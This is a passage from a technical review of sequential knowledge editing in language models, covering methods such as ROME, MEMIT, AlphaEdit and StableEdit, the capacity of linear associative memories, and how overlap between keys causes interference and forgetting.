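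Ma and colleagues' remedy, PRUNE, shrinks any singular value of the accumulated update that exceeds the original matrix's largest. In a test with 200 ROME edits to concept definitions, it raised LLaMA-2 7B's efficacy from 10.1% to 35.8% and its specificity from 5.3% to 46.7%. Ma and colleagues also compared the values returned for the first 100 edited facts with the values originally written. After 200 ROME edits, the two sets were far apart without PRUNE and close with it.

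In the longer 2026 comparison by Cao and colleagues, PRUNE's efficacy after 3,000 CounterFact edits was 7.9% on GPT-2 XL, below plain MEMIT's 25.7%, and zero on Llama-3-8B. On zsRE, it was 2.9% and zero, respectively. Ma and colleagues had warned that the underlying editing method limits how long PRUNE can protect a model. PRUNE shrinks the accumulated update after editing, which cannot recover edits whose values came from a model that had already broken down.

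### Shorter residuals with the same keys

Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, made 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B. The norms of the edited matrices grew to more than ten times their original values with MEMIT and to twice their original values with AlphaEdit. Before editing, layer 8's MLP contributed about 1% of the combined length of the vectors that the model's layers add to the hidden state. That share rose to 7% after AlphaEdit and almost 40% after MEMIT. After MEMIT, the five edited layers together contributed 85%, so the rest of the model had little influence.

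They measured this on Wikipedia text, so the growth affected the keys of ordinary tokens too. Growth in directions that no key uses would have done no harm. *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) reports the same growth on GPT-2 XL for four editing methods, along with falling scores on general tasks, but the two trends alone don't show which causes which.

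Gupta and colleagues also found that the search for new values runs too long. Llama-3-8B gives facts it learned before editing an average probability of 49%, but it gave newly edited facts 75% after AlphaEdit and 77% after MEMIT. Their early stopping rule ends the search once the new answer is the top prediction in every context used. They also add a penalty on the size of each weight change to MEMIT's objective, and ENCORE combines this penalty with early stopping. The scores below, in percent, compare the new answer's probability with the old one's, so a ruined model would score 50.

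| Method, after 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B | Efficacy | Generality | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 49.7 | 49.3 | 51.3 |
| MEMIT with early stopping | 65.8 | 57.6 | 50.3 |
| MEMIT with the size penalty | 85.7 | 77.1 | 58.5 |
| ENCORE | 88.8 | 78.2 | 60.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 72.7 | 63.4 | 52.9 |
| AlphaEdit with early stopping | 88.4 | 82.1 | 56.5 |

Early stopping is informative because it changes only the values, not the formula for the rows. It raised AlphaEdit's efficacy by almost 16 points, about as much as DeltaEdit's constraint did in a shorter run. The size penalty had a larger effect on MEMIT, but it also changes the rows by adding a multiple of the identity matrix to C.

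### When early edits help later ones

*More Edits, More Stable* studies editors that last much longer, for tens of thousands of edits or more. UltraEdit, the simplest of them, computes the value gradient once instead of searching for a new value. This gradient shows how the layer's output should change to make the new answer more likely. UltraEdit then normalises the gradient by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, both taken over all the edits so far. Finally, it solves a least-squares problem with a penalty on the size of the update.

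That least-squares problem contains only the keys of the current batch of 100 facts, with no C to protect Wikipedia's keys and no history term to protect earlier edits. If key overlap alone determined how long an editor lasts, UltraEdit should fail early. The table shows efficacy on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in percent, including the team's refinement, StableEdit.

| Method | zsRE, 20,000 edits | FEVER, 20,000 | UltraEditBench, 20,000 | WikiBigEdit, 17,000 |
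|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 36.8 | 0.0 | 27.3 | 24.9 |
| MEMIT | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 86.1 | 6.4 | 4.5 | 63.2 |
| UltraEdit | 90.1 | 95.4 | 85.7 | 79.6 |
| StableEdit | 90.6 | 97.9 | 88.9 | 81.2 |

FEVER consists of claims to judge true or false, while the other datasets consist of factual questions. StableEdit also edits different layers from AlphaEdit's usual ones, including layers near the end of the model, so normalisation isn't the only difference. The specificity scores are weak evidence of preserved knowledge. On FEVER, Mistral-7B's score on unrelated prompts rose from 2% before editing to 84% after it, probably because the model learned the answer format from the edits. Models edited with normalisation largely kept their scores on five general language tasks through 30,000 edits, which is better evidence of preservation.

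Removing normalisation lowered StableEdit's efficacy on Mistral-7B from 78.9% to 39.1%, which the team calls a dramatic collapse. The unedited model also scored 39.1%, so the edits had no measurable effect on efficacy. Without normalisation, the updates shrank almost to nothing, as expected from the small gradients. The gradients' variance was at most about 0.0001 in any direction, so dividing by the standard deviation enlarges them at least 100-fold. The team does not report raising the learning rate to compensate. Scale cannot explain, however, why successive updates were nearly orthogonal with normalisation but had cosines well away from zero without it.

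The team explains this by splitting each gradient into a part that all edits share and a part specific to the fact. The shared part would push every update in the same direction, and subtracting the mean removes it. The estimate of the mean is rough for the first edits, so some of the shared part remains. The estimate improves for later edits, which makes updates for unrelated facts nearly orthogonal on average and keeps their expected size bounded. Smaller updates also change the model more slowly, so the running statistics stay accurate.

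This would explain why edits in the second half of a sequence scored better when the editor had already made the first-half edits than when it started at the midpoint. StableEdit uses this effect by making some practice edits first. In a further test, the team used 100 examples to initialise the statistics without changing any weights. Scores differed from the full method's by an average of only 0.52 points, so the benefit comes mainly from the statistics.

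The proof assumes that the gradient distribution drifts more and more slowly. The team supports this by showing that the running estimates change less as editing continues. This is weak evidence, because an average over all past edits changes less with each new batch anyway.

Early edits can help later ones even while interference accumulates. The theorem concerns the dot product of two update matrices, which for single facts is (δ₁·δ₂)(u₁·u₂). As with O-Edit's constraint, this can be zero while the second edit still changes the output at the first key. Better normalisation makes new edits work better and slows the growth of interference to roughly the square root of the number of edits. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, StableEdit's efficacy on WikiBigEdit fell from 81.2% after 17,000 edits to 72.4% after 500,000. This decline suggests that some interference remains, but Hu and colleagues' claim that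 it grows linearly and without limit is too strong for these editors.

### Experiments that change one factor at a time

The change at an old key is a sum of shares times residuals, so the most useful experiments alter only the shares or only the residuals. DeltaEdit and early stopping come closest to altering only the residuals, since both keep AlphaEdit's row formula. Their gains of about 16 points show that the values account for a large part of the failure in long runs. Neither isolates the residuals completely, because both edit several layers and better values in a lower layer also keep the keys above it closer to normal.

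Liu and colleagues saw a larger effect when they changed where they read the key, but this also moved the edit to a different place in the computation. The John Smith tests give cleaner evidence that heavily overlapping keys are enough to cause failure.

Limits on update size do not separate the causes well, because a uniform penalty like FisherEdit's or ENCORE's changes both how much of an edit is written and which keys receive it. Cai and Cao tested whether any method that shrinks the total update would help sequential editing. They concluded that a smaller update is necessary but not sufficient, because the directions also matter. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) reaches a similar view by constraining directions instead of size. Its method, REVIVE, protects the directions with the largest singular values, and this also curbed the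 growth of the weights over long runs.

The claim that superposition is the fundamental cause of failure is therefore right only in the narrow sense that interference at another key requires some overlap. AlphaEdit's small average shares are compatible with anything from a negligible change to several full residuals. The size of the change depends on the length and direction of the values and, in editors that change several layers, on whether earlier damage has begun to distort the keys.

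## 2024 to 2026: how much overlap a linear memory tolerates

Hu and colleagues defined lossless editing strictly, requiring an edit to leave the memory's output at every other key unchanged. A looser standard allows those outputs to change as long as the model still gives the same answers.

The strict standard allows only m independent keys, as with Kohonen's least-squares memory, while the looser standard allows far more keys. For Llama-3-8B, the strict limit is 14,336 keys, although the output matrix has 58.7 million entries.

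### Why small errors leave the answer unchanged

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, worked out how many associations a memory can hold if it only has to pick the right answer. They gave each of N inputs a random key with d entries and each possible answer a random direction with d entries, all of length 1. The memory is the simple sum from 1972:

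W = u₁k₁ᵀ + u₂k₂ᵀ + …,

where u₁ is the direction of the answer that belongs to key k₁. To read the memory, multiply W by a key and choose the answer whose direction has the largest dot product with the output. A language model scores its next word in much the same way. Nichani and colleagues proved that, with high probability, this memory answers every input correctly once d² exceeds N times some power of log N. A matrix with d² parameters can therefore hold about d² associations, up to logarithmic factors, whereas exact recall stops at d.

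A memory with d = 1,024 and N = 4,096 holds four times as many keys as it has dimensions. When we read one key, the crosstalk from the other 4,095 adds up to a vector about twice as long as the stored value, so the memory fails by the strict standard. But the crosstalk points in a random direction, and in 1,024 dimensions a random vector of length 2 has a component of only about 0.06 along any particular answer. The right answer scores about 1, while the highest of the 4,095 wrong ones typically scores about 0.27.

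The proof tracks the margin, which is the score of the right answer minus the score of a given wrong one. Its average is 1 and its variance is about

2/d + 2N/d².

In the example, the variance is 0.0098, so the memory would give that wrong answer only if the margin fell ten standard deviations below its average. Capacity grows with the number of parameters rather than the number of dimensions because the N in the second term is divided by d².

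Overlap lets a linear memory hold more than d associations. If each key had its own dimension, there would be no crosstalk, but the memory could hold only d.

This capacity assumes that the keys and answer directions are random, which the keys of related subjects are not. It also assumes that no two inputs share an answer, but real facts repeat their answers heavily, since a great many people have French as their mother tongue. Nichani and colleagues warn that capacity may fall to about d when inputs share answers, and their variance calculation shows how. If c keys share each answer, the first term grows from 2/d to 2c/d, because those keys all push towards the same answer instead of in different directions. With 4,096 keys and 64 different answers, the margin is 2.7 standard deviations instead of ten, and errors become common. A nonlinearity can recover the lost capacity. When Nichani and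 colleagues trained two-layer networks to map inputs to 32 answers, the number of associations the networks could store still grew in proportion to the number of parameters.

The logarithmic factors also matter at realistic sizes. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) gives the condition in Nichani and colleagues' proof as d² far above N(log N)⁴. Taken at face value, that would cover only about 600 associations at d = 1,024, fewer than exact storage allows. The paper replaces it with an exact threshold for any linear memory, d² = 2N log N, which Giorlandino and colleagues also derived from a simplified version of the problem. At d = 1,024, this threshold allows roughly 48,600 associations, 47 times the limit for exact storage. If the same rule held for a rectangular matrix the size of Llama-3-8B's, one layer could hold about 2 million random associations with distinct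 answers. That is an extrapolation, but it suggests that a layer doesn't run out of room after a few thousand edits.

Even if a matrix has room for the revised facts, an editor still has to reach it from the matrix it starts with. Garcia and colleagues compared two ways of changing facts in a small transformer whose stored facts they knew. Replacing the whole MLP with one built for the revised facts gave a near-perfect score on a measure of both successful edits and the absence of side effects. Earlier editing methods scored as low as about 30% when they had to change 10% of the facts. An MLP could evidently hold the revised facts, so a lack of capacity doesn't explain the earlier methods' low scores.

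### Keys of related facts

*TANSAR* (Abdulla, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) studies the same kind of memory when its keys resemble each other, which is harder than when they are random. TANSAR is an external memory that supplies facts to a frozen language model, so an edit changes the memory and not the model's weights. Its keys come from a separate network that encodes the meaning of a sentence, so related facts get similar keys.

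Abdulla and colleagues first derived a limit that no choice of keys can beat. For n keys of length 1 in d dimensions, the squared crosstalk per key averages at least n/d − 1 when the values are orthonormal. Keeping the mean squared crosstalk below ε² therefore requires

n ≤ d(1 + ε²).

This limit relies on the same inequality as the lower bound on a single exact edit. When crosstalk is half as long as the stored value (ε = 0.5), the limit is 1.25d.

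The limit applies to a memory that adds up its associations, which is cruder than the least-squares memory behind ROME and MEMIT. For orthonormal values, the least-squares matrix has a mean squared error of at least 1 − d/n, so the same tolerance of 0.25 gives n ≤ 1.33d, a small improvement. Any linear memory that must return nearly the right vector has a capacity of about d, and only the looser standard raises it towards d².

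To see how far related keys fall short of this limit, Abdulla and colleagues generated keys with controlled similarity. Each key combined a direction shared by all keys, one of 64 topic directions and a random remainder. The table shows the mean squared crosstalk at d = 1,024 for a stored value of length 1.

| Keys | 256 stored | 1,024 stored | 4,096 stored | Right answers at 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
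| Lowest possible | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | |
| Random | 0.25 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 100% |
| Related | 1.13 | 4.20 | 17.30 | 99.5% |
| Related, with the average key subtracted | 0.63 | 2.57 | 10.17 | 100% |

Related keys had 4.2 to 4.5 times as much crosstalk as random ones. Crosstalk reached the 0.25 tolerance after 257 associations with random keys but only 58 with related keys. Subtracting the average key removed part of the excess, and whitening with C, which acts on every heavily used direction, should remove more.

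The memory nonetheless chose the right answer at least 98% of the time in every configuration up to n = 4d, even with crosstalk more than four times as long as the value. Abdulla and colleagues also derived a worst-case guarantee for individual associations, but it certified none of them when the values were random. The guarantee adds up the sizes of all the overlaps as if every one pushed towards the same wrong answer. With 256 random keys, that sum is already at least 1.6, while the guarantee allows less than 0.9. The pushes actually have different signs and mostly cancel, so a worst-case bound on interference can be correct without predicting how often a memory fails.

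The deletion experiment comes closer to editing, because removing one association disturbs the others by as much as adding it did. With 1,024 keys stored, the median change at another key was 1.5% of its output for random keys and 1.8% for related ones. At the most similar key, the change was 7.6% for random keys and 16.1% for related ones. These percentages understate the difference, because related keys have longer outputs, made mostly of crosstalk. As a share of the stored value, the change at the most similar key was about 0.11 for random keys and 0.38 for related ones. Similarity between keys therefore more than tripled the effect on the closest key but hardly changed the effect on a typical one, and no deletion changed any answer.

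These results come from simulations with synthetic keys and random values, not from a layer of a trained model. The test also reads the memory with exactly the keys that it stored, and high recall at those keys does not carry over to reworded questions about similar subjects. Abdulla and colleagues built a simulated knowledge graph with about 3,000 facts and 450 edits, in which entities formed clusters and queries were noisy. They then asked questions that needed two to four lookups in a row. Reading the whole matrix answered 1.3% of them. In a rerun, accuracy was 1.9% with or without the outdated facts. A nonlinear lookup over the same keys, which gives most of the weight to the best match, answered every question once the outdated facts were gone. The keys were therefore distinct enough to tell apart, and the linear sum caused the failure.

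### How interference adds up over thousands of edits

The table estimates what the two standards imply for sequential editing in Llama-3-8B. It assumes exact edits to one layer, all with residuals of the same length, and an overlap of 1/√m between each edit and an unrelated key. This is roughly the minimum derived earlier for the typical overlap, and equals 0.0084 for m = 14,336. The table shows how far the output at the unrelated key moves, as a multiple of one residual.

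| Edits | If the effects are independent | If every edit pushes the same way |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.84 |
| 1,000 | 0.26 | 8.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.84 | 84 |

Aligned effects grow linearly with the number of edits, while independent effects grow with its square root. Hu and colleagues' claim of linear growth applies to the aligned case, which requires both parallel residuals and overlaps of the same sign.

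The consequences of the movement in the middle column depend on the directions of the residuals. If the residuals point in unrelated directions, a movement of 0.84 spreads over the 4,096 entries of the hidden state, and its component along any one direction is about 0.013 of an edit, so few answers should change. If the residuals are all parallel and only the signs of the overlaps vary, the whole 0.84 lies along one answer, which could easily replace the correct one. Actual edits fall between these cases. If 500 of the 10,000 edits write the same answer, an unrelated key moves towards or away from that answer by about 0.19 of an edit. The same effect reduces Nichani and colleagues' capacity when inputs share answers.

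The estimate is probably optimistic for real editors. After 200 edits with MEMIT on Llama-3-8B, Cao and colleagues measured an average share about 2.6 times the value assumed here. MEMIT also edits several layers, which shifts the keys.

Its largest omission is the tail of the overlap distribution. The contributions of independent edits add as squares, so one edit to a key with an overlap of 0.5 moves a fact as much as 3,584 edits to typical unrelated keys. If one of the edited subjects is closely related to a fact's subject, the thousands of other edits may hardly affect that fact.

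### Why ROME failed much sooner

Hu and colleagues report that ROME and MEMIT degrade severely after "dozens or hundreds of editing steps". If the interference from each edit were independent, 100 edits would move an unrelated key by only 0.08 of a residual, which is too little to explain the degradation. Perfectly aligned interference could explain it, but is unlikely because ordinary edits write many different answers.

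Much of ROME's early failure came from individual edits rather than accumulated interference. Gupta and colleagues found that certain edits, which they called disabling edits, immediately made the model useless. The same edits did as much damage when made first on an unedited model, where no interference could have accumulated. They changed the weights about a thousand times as much as normal edits did.

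*Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) traces the collapse of models edited with ROME to ROME's code, which used two versions of the subject's key in the same formula, one averaged over random prefixes and the other taken from the bare prompt. The formula is meant to divide by the whitened dot product of the key with itself, which is always positive. With two different keys, the product can be close to zero, which makes the update enormous. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) reports that a corrected version made 5,000 consecutive edits to GPT-J without a collapse. Its weight changes were orders of magnitude smaller than the original code's and grew smoothly.

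For GPT-J, the estimate gives a movement of 0.55 of a residual after 5,000 edits if the effects are independent and 39 if they are aligned. A model that still works after 5,000 edits fits the first figure but hardly the second. This is a rough check, because *Rebuilding ROME* tracked general abilities, and a model can keep those while losing rarer facts. Correcting the code did not settle everything. In Cai and Cao's tests, ROME's efficacy on Mistral-7B fell to 28% after 1,000 edits, when independent effects would add up to only a quarter of one edit. Either some disabling edits remained in those runs, or the overlaps and residuals were much larger than the estimate assumes.

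### A test of overlap in fine-tuning

The best controlled test of key overlap comes from ordinary training. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) studied why models forget old facts when they learn new ones. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it did not, and its accuracy on other facts it had known fell by about 15 percentage points. Accuracy stayed stable when they left out the new facts, so learning them caused the forgetting.

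Kaplan and colleagues then varied only the subjects of the new facts, each of which placed an invented location in a real country. Some names were made from pieces of real place names, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others were random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Two intermediate sets replaced one or two tokens of the place-like names with pieces of identifiers. Before training on these facts, they measured the average cosine between the model's representations of each kind of name and of real cities. They then trained on 10,000 new facts of each kind.

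| New subjects | Average cosine with real cities | Drop in accuracy on old facts, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Invented names, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Invented names, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Invented names | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The drop grows with the cosine at every step. With a million new facts, it was 39 points for the invented names and at most 4 for the random identifiers. The model learned all the new facts in both cases. If it had run out of capacity, a million identifiers should have displaced old facts as well. This is stronger evidence than Hu and colleagues' uncontrolled forgetting test.

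Changing the kind of answer made little difference. With a million facts, the loss was 38 to 41 points for invented names and about 4 points for identifiers, whether the answers were real countries, invented countries or random labels. This doesn't contradict the evidence that aligned values damage long editing runs, because Kaplan and colleagues spread the facts over many answers and so did not test what happens when most edits write in the same direction.

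They explain the results with the memory that Nichani and colleagues analysed. One training step on a new fact, with key k_j and answer direction u_a, adds approximately

η(u_a − ū)k_jᵀ

to the memory. Here η is the learning rate, and ū is the average of all the answer directions, weighted by the model's current predictions. At a stored key k_h, the score of an answer with direction u_y therefore changes by

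η u_y·(u_a − ū) × (k_j·k_h).

The first factor depends only on the answers and the second only on the overlap between the keys. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece pushes every stored key towards "Greece" in proportion to that key's similarity to Bergadena's, so Milan, which has a similar key, moves a long way, while an unrelated subject barely moves.

Summed over all the new facts, the probability of forgetting the stored fact is approximately

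g( margin / (η√(S/d)) ),

where g is a decreasing function. The margin is the lead of the correct answer over its closest competitor before training, d is the number of entries in a key, and S is the sum of the squared overlaps (k_j·k_h)² over the new facts. This is the square-root estimate again with measured overlaps in place of 1/√m. For n random keys S would be n/m, and dividing by d accounts for the spread of the interference over many directions.

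Some evidence suggests that the margin matters. Kaplan and colleagues also tracked facts that the model had answered correctly only under some prompts, which should have smaller margins. In the same fine-tuning runs, accuracy fell by about 21 points on these facts and by 13 points on the facts the model had known reliably.

The formula ranks the four conditions correctly, but it fails when the number of facts also changes. A million identifiers with an average cosine of 0.45 give an S of at least 200,000. For 10,000 invented names, S cannot exceed 10,000, because no cosine is larger than 1. The formula predicts much more forgetting for the identifiers, but the loss was at most 4 points for the identifiers and 10.3 for the invented names.

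The likely reason is that a cosine of 0.45 between a random identifier and a city mostly reflects a component that all the model's representations share. This component shifts every stored fact by the same combination of answers. Kaplan and colleagues balanced the countries across the new facts, so those shifts would largely cancel. Their derivation assumes that every new fact has a different answer, which rules out this cancellation. A version of S without the shared component might fit both sets of results, but nobody has tested it.

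### What carries over to closed-form edits

A training step on one fact has the same form as a ROME edit, namely a written value times a row, so overlap between keys should matter in both. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only the MLPs, the model learned and forgot almost exactly as much as when they trained all its weights. When they trained only the attention layers, it learned almost no new facts and forgot little. This agrees with the decision in model editing to write facts to the MLPs.

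The row in a training step is the raw key, as in RoSE, but for ROME the sum should measure overlap with the coefficient p. This should also avoid much of the problem with the identifiers, because C shrinks the component that most keys share. Kaplan and colleagues measured hidden states, not the wide vectors that serve as MLP keys, so their cosines don't apply directly to edits.

The size of the effect doesn't carry over to ROME either. Fine-tuning changes every layer over many small steps, so the keys move, whereas the keys to a layer that ROME edits stay fixed. In Kaplan and colleagues' tests, the middle-layer representations of old subjects drifted by about 11% when the new names resembled real ones and by about 5% when they were identifiers.

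In their attempts to prevent forgetting, a penalty on the size of the weight change left forgetting near 10 points unless it was strong enough to block learning. In the first experiment, a penalty on changes to the model's predictions cut forgetting from about 15 points to 2. Limiting the size of an update protects all stored facts equally, whether or not their keys overlap with the new key. MEMIT's penalty on changes at the stored keys is closer to the penalty on predictions, but it protects the output of one matrix, not the model's final answers.

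An editor could compute the sum of p² for each stored fact before making any edits, and rank the facts by risk. Kaplan and colleagues compared average forgetting between groups of new facts. Neither they nor Hu and colleagues checked whether the individual facts most at risk were forgotten first.
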